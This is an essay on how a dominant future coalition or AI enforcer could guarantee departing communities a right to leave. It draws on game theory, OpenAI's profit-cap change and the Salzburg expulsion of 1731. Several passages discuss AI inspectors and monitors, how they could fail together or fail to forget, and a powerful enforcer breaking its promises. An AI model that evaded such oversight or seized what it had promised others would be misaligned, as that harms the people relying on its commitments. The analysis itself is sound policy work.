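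Inspecting every computation is far more intrusive than searching a house. If the island's residents include digital minds, their thoughts are computations, so the inspector would be reading their minds. A ban on mind crime requires this, because the victims would exist only in someone else's thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor privately owned computers, and compare this with the services that protect children from abuse. But child protection officers visit particular homes when they have grounds for concern, and few people would let them watch every home all the time.

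To reduce the loss of privacy, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind. It would see everything, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memory of the visit. Its code would be public so that both sides could check how it worked.

This would be much better than a human inspector with a notebook, but much depends on what the coalition may ask. A single yes or no about torture reveals little. If the coalition could choose its own questions, 14 yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify any one of the ten thousand, such as the author of an anonymous pamphlet. The guarantee should therefore fix the questions in advance. The two sides would also have to verify that the inspector running on the island was the published one and that it really forgot. No one has built such an inspector, and its ability to recognise suffering would be limited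 by the theory it worked from.

### Different checks for different harms

Forethought proposes matching the strictness of the checks to the damage a missed case would do. A few people avoiding their galactic taxes would do little harm, but a single failure to catch vacuum decay could destroy everyone, so surveillance against it must be extremely reliable. Forethought would like the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. With a million billion star systems, each system's chance of failure would have to be much smaller than one in a million billion.

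The table applies this idea to departing communities. The particular checks are suggestions.

| Harm | Condition | Check | If the check misses a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on others | No preparations to attack | Watch large factories and launch sites from outside | Neighbours can still defend themselves |
| Catastrophe that crosses borders | No work on self-spreading weapons | Constant monitoring of the few facilities capable of it | Possibly everyone dies |
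| Wasteful race | No claiming of stars that belong to others | Inspect probes before launch | Some resources go to waste |
| Large-scale cruelty | No running of minds in prolonged agony | Audit only large computing centres | Some minds suffer until someone notices |

The last row follows Forethought's code, which forbids *astronomical* suffering. *AI 2040*'s rules seem to forbid any slavery or torture. The stricter rule is morally more attractive, because even one tortured mind is too many. But an inspector looking for a single victim would have to examine every device on the island, whereas one looking for millions of victims could ignore devices below a certain size. A sensible compromise would make all torture illegal but routinely inspect only machines above a size threshold, and inspect smaller ones when there was specific evidence. The ten thousand, who did not want AI tutors, might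 choose to keep their computers below the threshold and avoid routine audits.

Forethought also hopes that only large-scale industrial technology would need watching, not individuals. That will be true only if anything dangerous still requires large facilities. If someone can make a virus in a kitchen or run a mind on 20 watts, monitoring only large facilities will miss many cases. Missing cases of cruelty is probably acceptable to protect privacy, but missing a virus that could kill everyone is not, so the island's small laboratories would need closer checks than its large computers.

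The inspectors could also fail. Forethought worries that if every nightwatchman shares one design, a single bug would disable them all, while using many designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose a hundred communities need inspectors and each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. With a single design, there is a 1 per cent chance that all the inspectors fail together. With a hundred independent designs, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails, but more than a few failures are very unlikely. A single well-tested design is therefore better against a catastrophe that one community could inflict on everyone, while several designs are better against cruelty because they make it much less likely that every victim loses protection at once.

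### How far to live and let live

Commenters on AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argued over whether short lists of prohibitions are enough. One objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. He thought rules against slavery and torture were vague and nowhere near sufficient. Even if they worked, he expected an enormous loss of the good that others could have done with the same resources.

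Another commenter answered that the obvious alternative was an all-out war of ideas over the future, in the hope that whoever won would be better than a liberal order. He said people used to fight constantly about religion, and agreeing to live and let live had turned out better than most other deals they had tried. He also said he would be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept the same dogma for more than a few thousand years.

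The first commenter replied that leaving others alone is not always best, citing the withdrawal of United States forces from Afghanistan, which he said was obviously terrible for women there. He also expected AI to preserve dogma by default, since fundamentalists already encourage one another not to question their faith. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI for many years, had argued in the same discussion that once some believers used AI assistants to keep themselves faithful, others would do the same to prove their own loyalty.

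The history of religious toleration is real evidence, but it comes mostly from rivals who could hurt one another. They stopped fighting partly because neither side could win without unacceptable losses. An enforcer with overwhelming force could win easily, so it has less to gain from a truce. The people these truces protected could also usually speak or fight for themselves, which a mind locked in a computer cannot do.

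The Afghan example shows how badly people can suffer when outsiders stay away. It is weaker evidence of what intervention would achieve, since the American war lasted twenty years, killed tens of thousands of civilians and ended with the Taliban back in power. A superhuman enforcer might do much better. But the women in the example needed safety, schooling and a way out, and a guaranteed right to leave the community can provide these without giving the enforcer a general power to correct the community's beliefs.

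Waste is a different complaint from cruelty. If the ten thousand used their sunlight to light empty cathedrals, others might regret the happy lives it could have supported, but nobody there would be suffering. A condition against waste would let the coalition take back any share at any time, because it could always think of a better use for it. People who worry about waste should raise it when the shares are set.

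A commenter on the Forethought proposal suggested limiting both dangers by increasing people's resources tenfold at a time and seeing what went wrong before the next increase. A person who now uses about 2,400 watts would need thirteen steps to reach an equal share of the Sun's output, which would take 130 years at ten years a step. Each step would limit the damage from an unforeseen kind of misuse and show inspectors what to look for. As with tranches of the exit share, the enforcer might invent reasons to withhold the rest, so the increases should happen automatically unless an independent judge finds a serious breach.

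### A test for conditions

A drafter could put every proposed condition through this test:

1. It appears on a closed list of forbidden acts, and nobody can add another without the leavers' agreement.
2. It prevents serious harm to people outside the community, or to minds inside it that cannot leave or protect themselves.
3. It uses the least intrusive check that is reliable enough for the harm in question.
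4. Someone other than the enforcer decides whether the leavers have broken it.

The closed list is hard to reconcile with new discoveries. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the code, for instance if someone found a new way to destroy the universe or if everyone voted for a new prohibition. These two kinds of update should follow different rules. A newly discovered virus is a new way to cause a harm already on the list, so a judge could add it quickly. A new prohibition restricts leavers in a way they never accepted, and eight billion voters could use one to impose AI tutors on the island. Leavers should be able to refuse new prohibitions, even though those who refuse would not be bound if people discovered an entirely new kind of harm.

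Forethought advises that new institutions should lapse unless someone renews them, which suits inspections well. The ban on torture could be permanent, while the right to audit computers could expire every twenty years unless the inspectors showed they still needed it.

Finding a judge for unclear cases may be the hardest part. Neyman suggests in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* that an AI could settle them by simulating what a chosen panel of people would agree on, or by working out a fair bargain between the world's powers in proportion to their strength. The bargain would not help people who leave, because they have almost no strength. A panel could work if the departing communities chose some of its members. One commenter on Neyman's proposal observed that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even though they could have found some. Better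 judges would not change that, so this part of the test depends on whatever makes the enforcer keep its commitments in general.

The judge should also control the penalty. If the island's computing centre is running tortured minds, the remedy is to stop the program and rescue the minds. The whole community should not lose its island over a breach, or the coalition would gain by finding breaches.

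### "No harmful culture"

One vague condition can cancel an otherwise generous guarantee. Suppose the coalition gives the ten thousand their island, power plant and a full share of sunlight on the single condition that they maintain "no harmful culture". Most of them sign because they do not think their culture is harmful.

Five years later, a coalition official reports that the island's children do worse in mathematics than children with AI tutors. The coalition calls this a harm and says the schools causing it are part of a harmful culture. Its inspectors ask to see lessons, sermons and family conversations to find out how far the harm has spread, because culture is in all of them. The coalition then rules on its own complaint and orders the island to install AI tutors. The ten thousand have lost their valley and their old neighbours, and are again under the rule they left to escape.

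The coalition's officials may sincerely believe that children without tutors are suffering. Even rules that sound much narrower can be interpreted this broadly. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* suggests that people who forcibly aligned their offspring with themselves could be violating *AI 2040*'s universal rights. That suggestion was about people who might produce obedient descendants to claim more resources, but an official who disliked the island's religion could describe its Sunday school as forcible alignment too.

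The clause fails every part of the test. It specifies no act, it covers practices that harm nobody, checking compliance would require watching everything, and the coalition itself would judge whether someone had broken it. The ten thousand should ask the coalition which harms it has in mind. If it fears that parents will beat their children or keep them from learning to read, the guarantee can forbid those things specifically. If it cannot name a harm, the clause should be removed before anyone signs.

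## Why a dominant power might break its promise to leavers

Suppose the coalition is still competing for control of AI and needs all the support it can get, so it drops the clause about harmful culture and agrees to everything else the ten thousand want. Its officials may sincerely intend to keep the promise, but once the coalition has won, keeping it will only be a burden to them. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise benefits everyone when made, but the promiser will later gain by breaking it. If the ten thousand foresee this, they may turn down a guarantee that both sides want.

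Ordinary trade has the same problem. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), describe a buyer and a seller who each end up with 3 from an honest sale. If the buyer takes the goods and doesn't pay, she ends up with 5 and the seller with nothing. A seller who expects this will not trade, which leaves each of them with 1. A court solves the problem by making the cheat pay damages and legal costs, which cuts her 5 to 2. She is then better off paying for the goods, so the seller rarely has to sue. But no court can compel the enforcer, because a judge who ruled for the ten thousand would need the coalition's own machines to carry out the ruling.

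### A majority that will grow stronger

The political scientist James Fearon applied this reasoning to minorities in *Commitment Problems and the Spread of Ethnic Conflict* (1998). When Croatia left Yugoslavia in 1991, the Serbs of the Krajina region had to decide whether to trust the new government or break away at once. The government's army was weak but would be stronger in a few years.

Suppose 100 is at stake. The minority has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war now, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 30 to the minority and 50 to the majority. Both would prefer a peaceful deal that gave the minority 35 and the majority 65. But once the majority has built its army, the minority's chance of winning falls to 15 per cent and war is worth only 5 to it. The majority can then cut the minority's share from 35 to 5, and the minority will have to accept. A minority that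 expects this fights now, even though both sides know they would be better off if the deal held.

The Krajina Serbs did fight, and held the region until 1995, when a much stronger Croatian army retook most of it within days and at least 150,000 Serbs fled. Fearon's model fits these events, though other factors also pushed the Serbs towards war, including weapons from Belgrade and memories of massacres in the 1940s.

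The ten thousand could not win a war, but they face a similar choice about when to leave. They might do better to take 30 now than to wait for a promised 100 that the coalition could later cut to 5.

Powell (2006) argues that several supposedly separate causes of war, including disputes over things nobody can divide, are really commitment problems. The minority in the example loses 25 by waiting, the difference between 30 and 5. If the majority handed over 25 at once, in a form it could not take back, the minority would have no reason to fight. If the majority could hand over only 15, because the rest consisted of future jobs and fair treatment, the minority would still fight. Much depends on how fast power shifts. AI might shift it within a year or two, which would leave the majority little time to hand over an island with a working power station.

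### Why the ruler cannot sell his power

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu asked why people cannot bargain their way out of bad government. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient arrangement, no matter who holds the rights at the start. If that were true of politics, subjects could pay a wasteful ruler to stop being wasteful.

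Say a ruler takes 50 from an economy that produces 100. If people felt safe from him, they would invest more and produce 150, enough to pay him 70 and keep 80. But if he stays in power, he can take the extra wealth once it exists, and if he gives up power, they have no reason to go on paying him. So the ruler keeps his power and the economy stays at 100. Acemoglu argues that the deal fails because nobody can enforce a contract against the state. The coalition has the same problem with leavers, because it cannot be sure they will keep to their standing conditions once they are out of reach.

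*The Political Coase Theorem*, by Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, reports a laboratory test of this idea. Groups did better when participants had more ways to bind themselves, even when doing so meant transferring some power. Only large increases in the ability to commit made much difference, and people who could hardly bind themselves at all cooperated more than the theory predicted, which is mildly encouraging. But the experimenter enforces every commitment in a laboratory, and leavers would have nobody to do that for them.

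### How English kings became better borrowers

England after 1688 is the standard example of a government that learned to make believable promises. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe its kings' earlier abuses. The Crown took a forced loan of almost £100,000 in 1617 and did not repay it until 1628. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to create only a fixed number, then sold more until the price fell to £220. In 1640 Charles I's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

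These kings ruined their reputations, even though a good reputation would have made it easier to borrow. North and Weingast point out that a ruler who may lose a war cares little about his credit ten years later. Rulers also turned on old lenders when they found new ones. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants could lend on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Knights Templar in similar circumstances.

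In 1688 Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary. After that, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented the kind of people who lent money, and its side had removed two kings in forty years, so the next king had reason to fear the same. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years.

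Critics doubt that Britain's reforms reassured lenders so much. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) finds that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades, partly because of wars, and that Britain borrowed no more cheaply than countries with weaker property rights. Sussman's *Financial Developments in London* also cites Gregory Clark's finding that returns on capital barely changed. If even a successful reform took forty years to earn lenders' trust, people deciding whether to leave next year cannot wait for proof that a dominant power will keep its promise.

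In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) makes the narrower claim that the kings' main failing was not respecting Parliament's rights. He thinks Parliament fixed this by granting taxes for short periods. By his estimate, the revenue Parliament could threaten to end rose from about 7 per cent of James II's income to 69 per cent of William's. Parliament also banned any standing army without its consent. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year before the revolution and had tripled by 1700.

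Cox's version is more useful to a drafter because it shows that the king needed money that Parliament could withhold and soldiers that Parliament had to approve. An enforcer with its own automated economy and army does not depend on anyone else for either. North and Weingast themselves think the king's opponents would probably have failed in the 1640s if the Crown had had a standing army.

The new regime was also less reliable in keeping its promises to people with no seats in Parliament. Under the Treaty of Limerick of 1691, its defeated Irish opponents could sail to France, and about 14,000 soldiers did so almost at once. Catholics who stayed were supposed to keep the religious freedom they had under Charles II. The Irish Parliament, by then entirely Protestant, left that clause out when it ratified the treaty in 1697, and it later banned Catholics from buying land.

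### When keeping the promise pays

If the enforcer cares only about its own gain, it will keep its word when

*s* ≤ *pc* + *dv*/(1 − *d*)

Here *s* is the one-time gain from seizing the share, *p* is the chance of punishment, *c* is the loss it would inflict, and *v* is the yearly value of cooperation, which a breach would end. The discount factor *d* is today's value of a gain of 1 next year, so at 0.9 the enforcer values 100 next year as much as 90 now. The last term is the total discounted value of cooperation in all future years, *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* and so on, which comes to nine times *v* when *d* is 0.9.

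Suppose the share is worth 60 to the coalition.

| Situation | *v* | *d* | Value of cooperation | Expected punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coalition needs the leavers' cooperation | 10 | 0.9 | 90 | None |
| It needs them but fears it may soon fall | 10 | 0.8 | 40 | 20 |
| Automation has replaced most of what they offered | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 51 |

In the first case, the dominant power keeps its promise without any threat of punishment. The second case is that of a king at war. In the third, the expected punishment must be 51, which could be a certain loss of 51 or a one-in-ten chance of losing 510.

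Patience cannot replace punishment when the asset an enforcer could seize yields an income, because patience raises the value of that asset too. An enforcer that expected to rule for thousands of years might have a *d* of 0.99, and then even a *v* of 1 would be worth 99, which is more than 60. But a power station that produces 6 a year is worth 60 only at a discount factor of 0.9, and at 0.99 it is worth 600. For assets like this, the enforcer is roughly comparing the 6 a year it could take with the 1 a year it would lose, and patience does not change which is larger.

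Hong Kong gives a rough idea of what happens when *v* falls. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that the territory would keep its way of life for fifty years after the 1997 handover. Hong Kong's economy was about 18 per cent the size of the mainland's at the handover, but only a little over 2 per cent by 2020. That year, after months of mass protests, Beijing imposed a national security law that the authorities have used to imprison much of the opposition. Britain called the law a breach of the treaty, while China said it had restored order. The protests gave Beijing a motive separate from Hong Kong's economic size, but breaking with the territory would have hurt China far more in 1997.

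### OpenAI's profit caps

OpenAI has already changed a promise about sharing the gains from advanced AI. When it began taking money from investors in 2019, it capped their profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company, whose mission was to benefit humanity. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years.

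Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one AI developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. The company also needed huge sums for computing, and investors wanted normal shares. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round that spring, could cut its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

Critics, including some former employees, replied that the caps were meant for the case where AI made its owners unimaginably rich, and that OpenAI was removing them just as this began to look possible. Mowshowitz called the plan potentially the largest theft in human history.

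Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps let investors take $1 trillion in total. If the company were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have got nothing under the caps but would get $130 billion from its new 26 per cent stake. At $10 trillion, it would have got $9 trillion under the caps but would get $2.6 trillion from the stake. Leaving aside the possible extra shares, the change helps the nonprofit if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion and hurts it above that. So it is unfair to say that OpenAI simply took the money back, but the critics are right that the public lost most if the company becomes extremely valuable, which is the case the caps were written for.

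OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have taken it to court. Some of the original arrangement therefore survived because officials had power over the company. The intended beneficiary was humanity, but no individual had a claim they could enforce. This is a good reason for an exit guarantee to name the people who hold each share.

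### Whether trade makes peace pay

Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with conflict between people and AI systems that want different things. They argue that a contract not to attack would be worthless, since the winner of a war would leave nobody able to sue. They also distrust a bare right to decent treatment. Such a right takes from one side to give to the other, so the more generous it is, the more the giver gains by going back on it. An exit share has the same weakness, because the larger the share, the more a dominant power gains by withholding it.

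Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, such as computing time for a vaccine, and each would be better off with the other around. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gains 5,000 and ends the game. Each honest trade gives both sides 3, and they can trade again. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

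This count gives the last trade the same value as the first. If the parties discount future trades by 10 per cent a year, endless weekly trades are worth only about 1,500 today, which is less than the gain from attacking, while daily trades are worth about 10,400, which is more. The argument therefore holds only if trade is frequent or valuable, as well as endless.

The model also needs the two sides to be reasonably well matched. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, Salib agreed with the interviewer, Filan, that it does not fit an AI so strong that it has nothing to fear from people. He added that the stronger side would still have to consider the other's value as a trading partner. He and Goldstein think that people may have something to sell for a long time because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that does everything better may find its time so valuable that it pays people to do the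 less valuable work.

That is a good argument for trading with people rather than ignoring them, but it does not show that trading with the weaker side is worth more than taking what it owns. If the ten thousand's work is worth 1 a year to the coalition and their power station produces 6 a year, the coalition gains by taking the power station and losing the trade. When power is very unequal, the argument fails unless the leavers have something unusually valuable to sell.

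A seizure might still frighten other owners into investing less if the leavers' titles belong to the same legal system as everyone else's. If the coalition lost another 6 a year as a result, *v* would rise from 1 to 7, cooperation would be worth 63, and the promise would hold. This protects leavers only while the coalition depends on what those other owners do.

### The remedies and where they fail

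Reputation deters a power from breaking its promises when others see the breach and respond. In 1358 the Hanseatic League, an association of German trading towns, moved its merchants out of Bruges after years of complaints about their treatment. One merchant's departure would hardly have mattered, but losing them all hurt the city, and they returned two years later on better terms. Departing communities could likewise agree to stop dealing with an enforcer that robbed any one of them. This fails if the enforcer does not need their business, or if it disguises the breach as a tax or a low appraisal, because observers may then disagree about whether it broke its word. Salib told Filan that reputation works best among people who deal with one another repeatedly, and most people would leave an order only once.

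An outside guarantor can punish a breach, as France and Sweden promised to do when they guaranteed the peace of 1648 in the Holy Roman Empire. The guarantor must be strong enough to act and must still care when the breach happens. Britain could not make China keep its promise to Hong Kong, but it opened a new visa route in 2021, and more than 150,000 people have used it to move. The Hong Kong authorities then stopped many of them from withdrawing their pension savings early, because they no longer recognised the British passports these people had used, and Britain could not secure the money for them. If a single enforcer governed the whole world, there would be no outside power to take leavers in or to provide what they were owed.

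If no such outsider exists, the drafter can try to divide the enforcer's own force, so that several bodies must agree before anyone uses it against leavers. The enforcer may respond by choosing who sits on those bodies. In the 1680s the English Crown issued new charters to many of the towns that elected members of Parliament, and North and Weingast report that those towns then elected 104 members, only one of them from the opposition Whigs. The scheme collapsed largely because James II later alienated his own supporters. Division also fails unless at least one body has its own reason to refuse. If three bodies would each gain 20 from a seizure and each lose only 3 in future cooperation, all three will agree to it.

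Handing over assets in advance leaves the coalition less to seize. If the ten thousand already hold 45 of the 60, and the coalition cannot take it back, it can gain only 15 by breaking its promise. The loss of cooperation worth 9 offsets most of that gain, so expected punishment need supply only the other 6. But if the coalition could retake the 45, losing only 5 in the process, it would gain another 40, for a total of 55. Early transfer therefore does little to reduce the temptation unless the leavers can defend what they hold.

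With mutual hostages, each side gives the other something it would hate to lose. When the English released King John II of France in 1360, he left several hostages, including his son Louis, as security for his ransom. Louis escaped in 1363. John thought his honour required him to return to London, so he went back and died there. Few rulers are so scrupulous, and a guarantee should not use people as hostages. The coalition could instead deposit assets worth 51 with a neutral party, which would give them to the leavers if the coalition broke its promise. This would be just enough to deter the coalition if forfeiture were certain.

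Even a huge deposit that the coalition would lose if it broke its promise may not deter a determined ruler. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it kept about $300 billion of its reserves in countries that then froze them. The deposit would also have to be held somewhere the coalition could not reach. The leavers might leave part of their own share on deposit, to be forfeited if they built forbidden weapons, but the coalition could steal any deposit it held.

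The effects of these remedies can add up. If 30 is handed over securely, cooperation is worth 9 and the deposit is 21, the coalition no longer gains by breaking its promise. Most of these remedies have to be in place before the coalition wins, because afterwards nobody can make it pay a deposit or share control of its army.

### Successors and windfalls

The people who made the promise will eventually lose power or die, and their successors may break it. Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598, which gave Protestants the right to worship and which he called perpetual and irrevocable. He also let them hold dozens of fortified towns. His son took away their military strength in the 1620s. His grandson, Louis XIV, revoked the edict in 1685, claiming that so many Protestants had converted that it no longer served a purpose. He also forbade ordinary Protestants to emigrate, though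 around 200,000 did.

Even if each successor has only a 10 per cent chance of breaking a promise, the promise has a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven successors. A drafter can improve these odds by putting the guarantee in the same document that gives successors their power. George I owed the British throne to a law that Parliament had passed in 1701, so he could hardly deny that Parliament's laws bound him. An AI enforcer might outlast any dynasty, but each retrained version would also be a kind of successor.

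A dominant power may also break its promise because what it promised has become more valuable. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills three years later. The treaty required three-quarters of the adult Sioux men to consent before any of the land was given up, but only about a tenth had signed. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of more than $100 million, most of it interest, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

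If something on the island raised the value of the leavers' share from 60 to 600, the 90 that the coalition gains from cooperation would no longer be enough to protect it. The leavers could agree in advance to pay the coalition half of any such increase, in this case 270. That would leave 330 to seize, which is less tempting but still more than 90.

The leavers would be safer owning a small fraction of many different assets. If asteroid metals became ten times as valuable, the coalition's own holdings would rise in value along with theirs, and robbing the ten thousand leavers would add only about a millionth to what it already had. Even a weak moral reluctance might outweigh so small a gain. The island is harder to protect because the leavers cannot spread their homes across many places, and the coalition might want that particular site.

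## The right to emigrate in the Holy Roman Empire

The longest test of a guaranteed right to leave was in the Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred territories in central Europe under an elected emperor. From 1555 the Empire's law let some subjects emigrate for religious reasons, and the right lasted in varying forms until the Empire ended in 1806. A prince who ignored it risked opposition from courts, rival princes and foreign kings. Even so, the archbishop of Salzburg was able to use it to expel some 20,000 of his own subjects in 1731.

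### The Peace of Augsburg

In 1555, after years of conflict, the Catholic and Lutheran princes agreed at Augsburg that each ruler could choose either faith for his own lands. RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555*, part of an educational project on religious toleration, explains that only the princes and self-governing cities had this choice. Their subjects had to follow the ruler's faith or emigrate.

Section 24 of the peace let subjects of the other faith sell their goods and leave with their wives and children (English translation in German History Intersections, *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*). Before leaving, they had to pay "a reasonable sum for freedom from servile obligations and for taxes in arrears". The section left the amount to local custom.

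Emigrants usually paid a departure tax on the property they took with them. Wilhelm, in *Auswanderung aus Bayern und Einwanderung in Nordamerika im Spiegel der Gesetze, 1683–2003*, puts it at 10 per cent in most cases. Serfs, who were legally bound to a lord, also had to buy their freedom, at a price that varied by lord. A free farmer who sold his property for 500 gulden would normally leave with 450, while a serf with the same 500 might leave with far less.

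The peace recognised only Catholics and Lutherans, so Calvinists and Anabaptists had no rights under it. According to German History Intersections, lords could still decide until 1648 whether their serfs could leave. No prince had to admit emigrants, even those who shared his faith. Emigrants also had no claim to anything beyond their own property.

### What the Peace of Westphalia added

The Thirty Years' War grew partly out of quarrels over these rules. Article V of the Treaty of Osnabrück, one of the two treaties that made up the Peace of Westphalia, rewrote them when the war ended in 1648. Subjects who had practised their faith at any time in 1624, the reference year, could generally continue to practise it. A prince who converted later could therefore no longer make them follow him or leave.

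Subjects without such a record had fewer rights. Section 34, in the translation by German History in Documents and Images, required rulers to tolerate them and let them worship at home or attend services in neighbouring territories. They could also send their children to schools of their own faith abroad or hire private teachers. Section 35 forbade rulers to exclude them from guilds, hospitals, inheritances or churchyards. The ten thousand would probably not want to leave their valley if the coalition let them hire private teachers.

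Section 36 gave emigrants more rights than Augsburg had. They could sell their property or leave it with relatives to manage, and could come back without a passport as often as their affairs required. Section 37 gave dissenters already living in a territory when the peace took effect at least five years to leave, and people who changed their faith later at least three. It also forbade excessive departure charges. Calvinists now had the same rights as Lutherans, and serfs could emigrate too.

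But section 36 covered people whose lord had ordered them to emigrate as well as those who wanted to go. German History in Documents and Images describes the treaty as ending rulers' right to make subjects choose between conforming and leaving. That is a fair summary of section 34 but hard to reconcile with section 36, which a ruler who wanted to get rid of dissenters would naturally rely on.

The emperor kept most of his own lands out of the bargain. Protestant exiles could return to Austria only if they obeyed its laws, which seldom allowed Protestant worship. In the 18th century, the emperor's family, the Habsburgs, deported nearly 4,000 Austrian Protestants to Transylvania, at the far end of their dominions, where they could practise their faith but remained Habsburg subjects.

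### Who could enforce it

The treaty gave emigrants three kinds of protector. The first was the Empire's two high courts. *Instrumentum Pacis Osnabrugensis*, the treaty's text in German, specified that the Imperial Chamber Court would have 50 judges, 24 of them nominated by Protestants. Equal numbers of judges from each faith would hear any dispute between Catholic and Protestant estates, the princes and cities with seats in the Empire's assembly. This kept either side from controlling the court, though an evenly divided bench could deadlock.

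The Protestant estates, organised as the Corpus Evangelicorum, were a second protector. They took up the complaints of Protestants living under Catholic princes. The Catholics could not outvote them on religious matters in the assembly, because the treaty required the two sides to agree.

France and Sweden had signed the peace and were its outside guarantors. If a dispute went unsettled for three years, every party to the treaty had to help the injured side, by force if necessary. That might deter a prince from seizing a neighbour's land, but a family that had just lost its farm would have a long time to wait for help.

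### The expulsion from Salzburg

Salzburg was a Catholic state ruled by its archbishop, but thousands of peasants in its mountain valleys were Lutherans, many of them secretly. In the 1680s the archbishop expelled Protestants from one valley and made them leave their children under 15 behind. Leopold Anton von Firmian, who became archbishop in 1727, sent missionaries to find and convert the remaining Lutherans. Some families asked to emigrate, and he refused. In June 1731 the peasants petitioned the Corpus Evangelicorum, on behalf of about 18,500 people, for the right to either worship or emigrate freely.

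Firmian tried to cut them off from their protectors. When 23 delegates set out for the Empire's assembly at Regensburg, the authorities in Austria arrested most of them and confiscated a list of 17,764 names. The emperor issued a proclamation, telling the peasants to obey but also assuring them that they could safely write to him with complaints, so Firmian did not publish it. He brought in the emperor's troops instead. On 31 October he signed a decree expelling the Protestants and cited their own request to emigrate in support of it.

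| | Treaty of Osnabrück | Firmian's decree |
|---|---|---|
| Time to leave | At least three years | Eight days for people without land; one to three months for owners, depending on their wealth |
| Property | Sell it or have someone manage it | Sell it before the deadline |
| Visits home | As often as business required | None, ever |
| Staying | Worship at home | Return to the Catholic Church within 15 days |

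The decree also charged emigrants 10 per cent of their property, which was the usual rate. Firmian could argue that he had the right to expel the Protestants because they had had no recognised worship in 1624. To avoid giving them the treaty's three years to leave, he called them rebels who had forfeited its benefits. There had been angry meetings and threats, but the weapons his officials collected in the Gastein valley were unfit for a war. Most were in very poor condition, including rusty halberds and swords without scabbards.

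Soldiers began removing farmhands and maids on 24 November. They took people from their homes and the fields, often without letting them pack. Firmian had not arranged for them to cross Bavaria, so they waited at the border for weeks in the cold.

Prussia, Denmark and the Netherlands threatened to retaliate against their own Catholics. Firmian's envoy at Regensburg gave the Protestant estates a forged copy of the decree with milder terms, but they discovered the forgery. The emperor wanted the quarrel settled because he needed votes from both sides for a law that would secure his daughter's inheritance.

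In February 1732 Firmian's chancellor therefore wrote a petition in the peasants' name, begging forgiveness for their misdeeds and asking to leave on 24 April, without mentioning the three years. Local judges, under secret orders not to reveal who had written it, got most of the peasants to sign. An enforcer could produce this kind of consent much more easily, since its AI could write a different petition for each family.

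Two of the peasants' delegates first sought help from Sweden, one of the treaty's guarantors, but learned that it could use miners and not farmers. They then went to the Prussian court, and on 2 February King Frederick William I invited the Salzburgers to settle in his lands. He offered them daily travel money and declared that anyone who accepted was already a Prussian subject, whom Salzburg would have to release with their property. Plague and war had depopulated East Prussia, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Allegorical Depiction of King Frederick William I*, so he had use for settlers. Württemberg, which was also Lutheran but had no land to spare, kept only the few with useful skills and encouraged the others to move on.

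More than 20,000 people had to leave, according to Theibault's *Salzburg Expulsion*, and 12,000 of them had settled in East Prussia by 1734. Another count gives 22,151 emigrants, of whom about 16,000 reached East Prussia and more than 800 died on the way. A few dozen sailed to the British colony of Georgia.

Frederick William of Prussia wanted his settlers quickly, so the Protestant estates stopped insisting on the treaty's three years, which would have let the peasants sell their farms properly. Prussia, the peasants' strongest protector, thus gained from giving up that part of the treaty.

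### What happened to the farms

So many farms were for sale at once that few owners could find a buyer within months. Most left tenants in charge, some of whom pocketed the income and let the buildings decay. In 1734 Frederick William sent a commissioner, Christoph von Plotho, to sell the farms and collect what people owed the emigrants. The two governments expected this to take two months, but it took three years.

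Salzburg's control over who could buy the farms was the main obstacle. It turned away anyone a court had ever questioned about religion, which ruled out many of the neighbours. It preferred Catholics from Tyrol and Bavaria, even if they offered less, but few of them wanted steep mountain farms. Officials had secret orders to show Plotho only the archive records that Salzburg had approved.

In Gastein, the district judge had to give his opinion of every buyer. He advised against several and then acquired the farms himself, some in the names of his father and his wife, although officials were forbidden to buy. His wife paid 650 gulden for one farm and evicted the emigrant's wife, who had stayed behind and reckoned that her husband owed her 713 gulden. The evicted woman tried to send her son-in-law to Plotho, but the judge refused him a travel pass. The chancellor ordered the judge to sell all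 his farms, but the judge delayed until he moved to another district in 1737.

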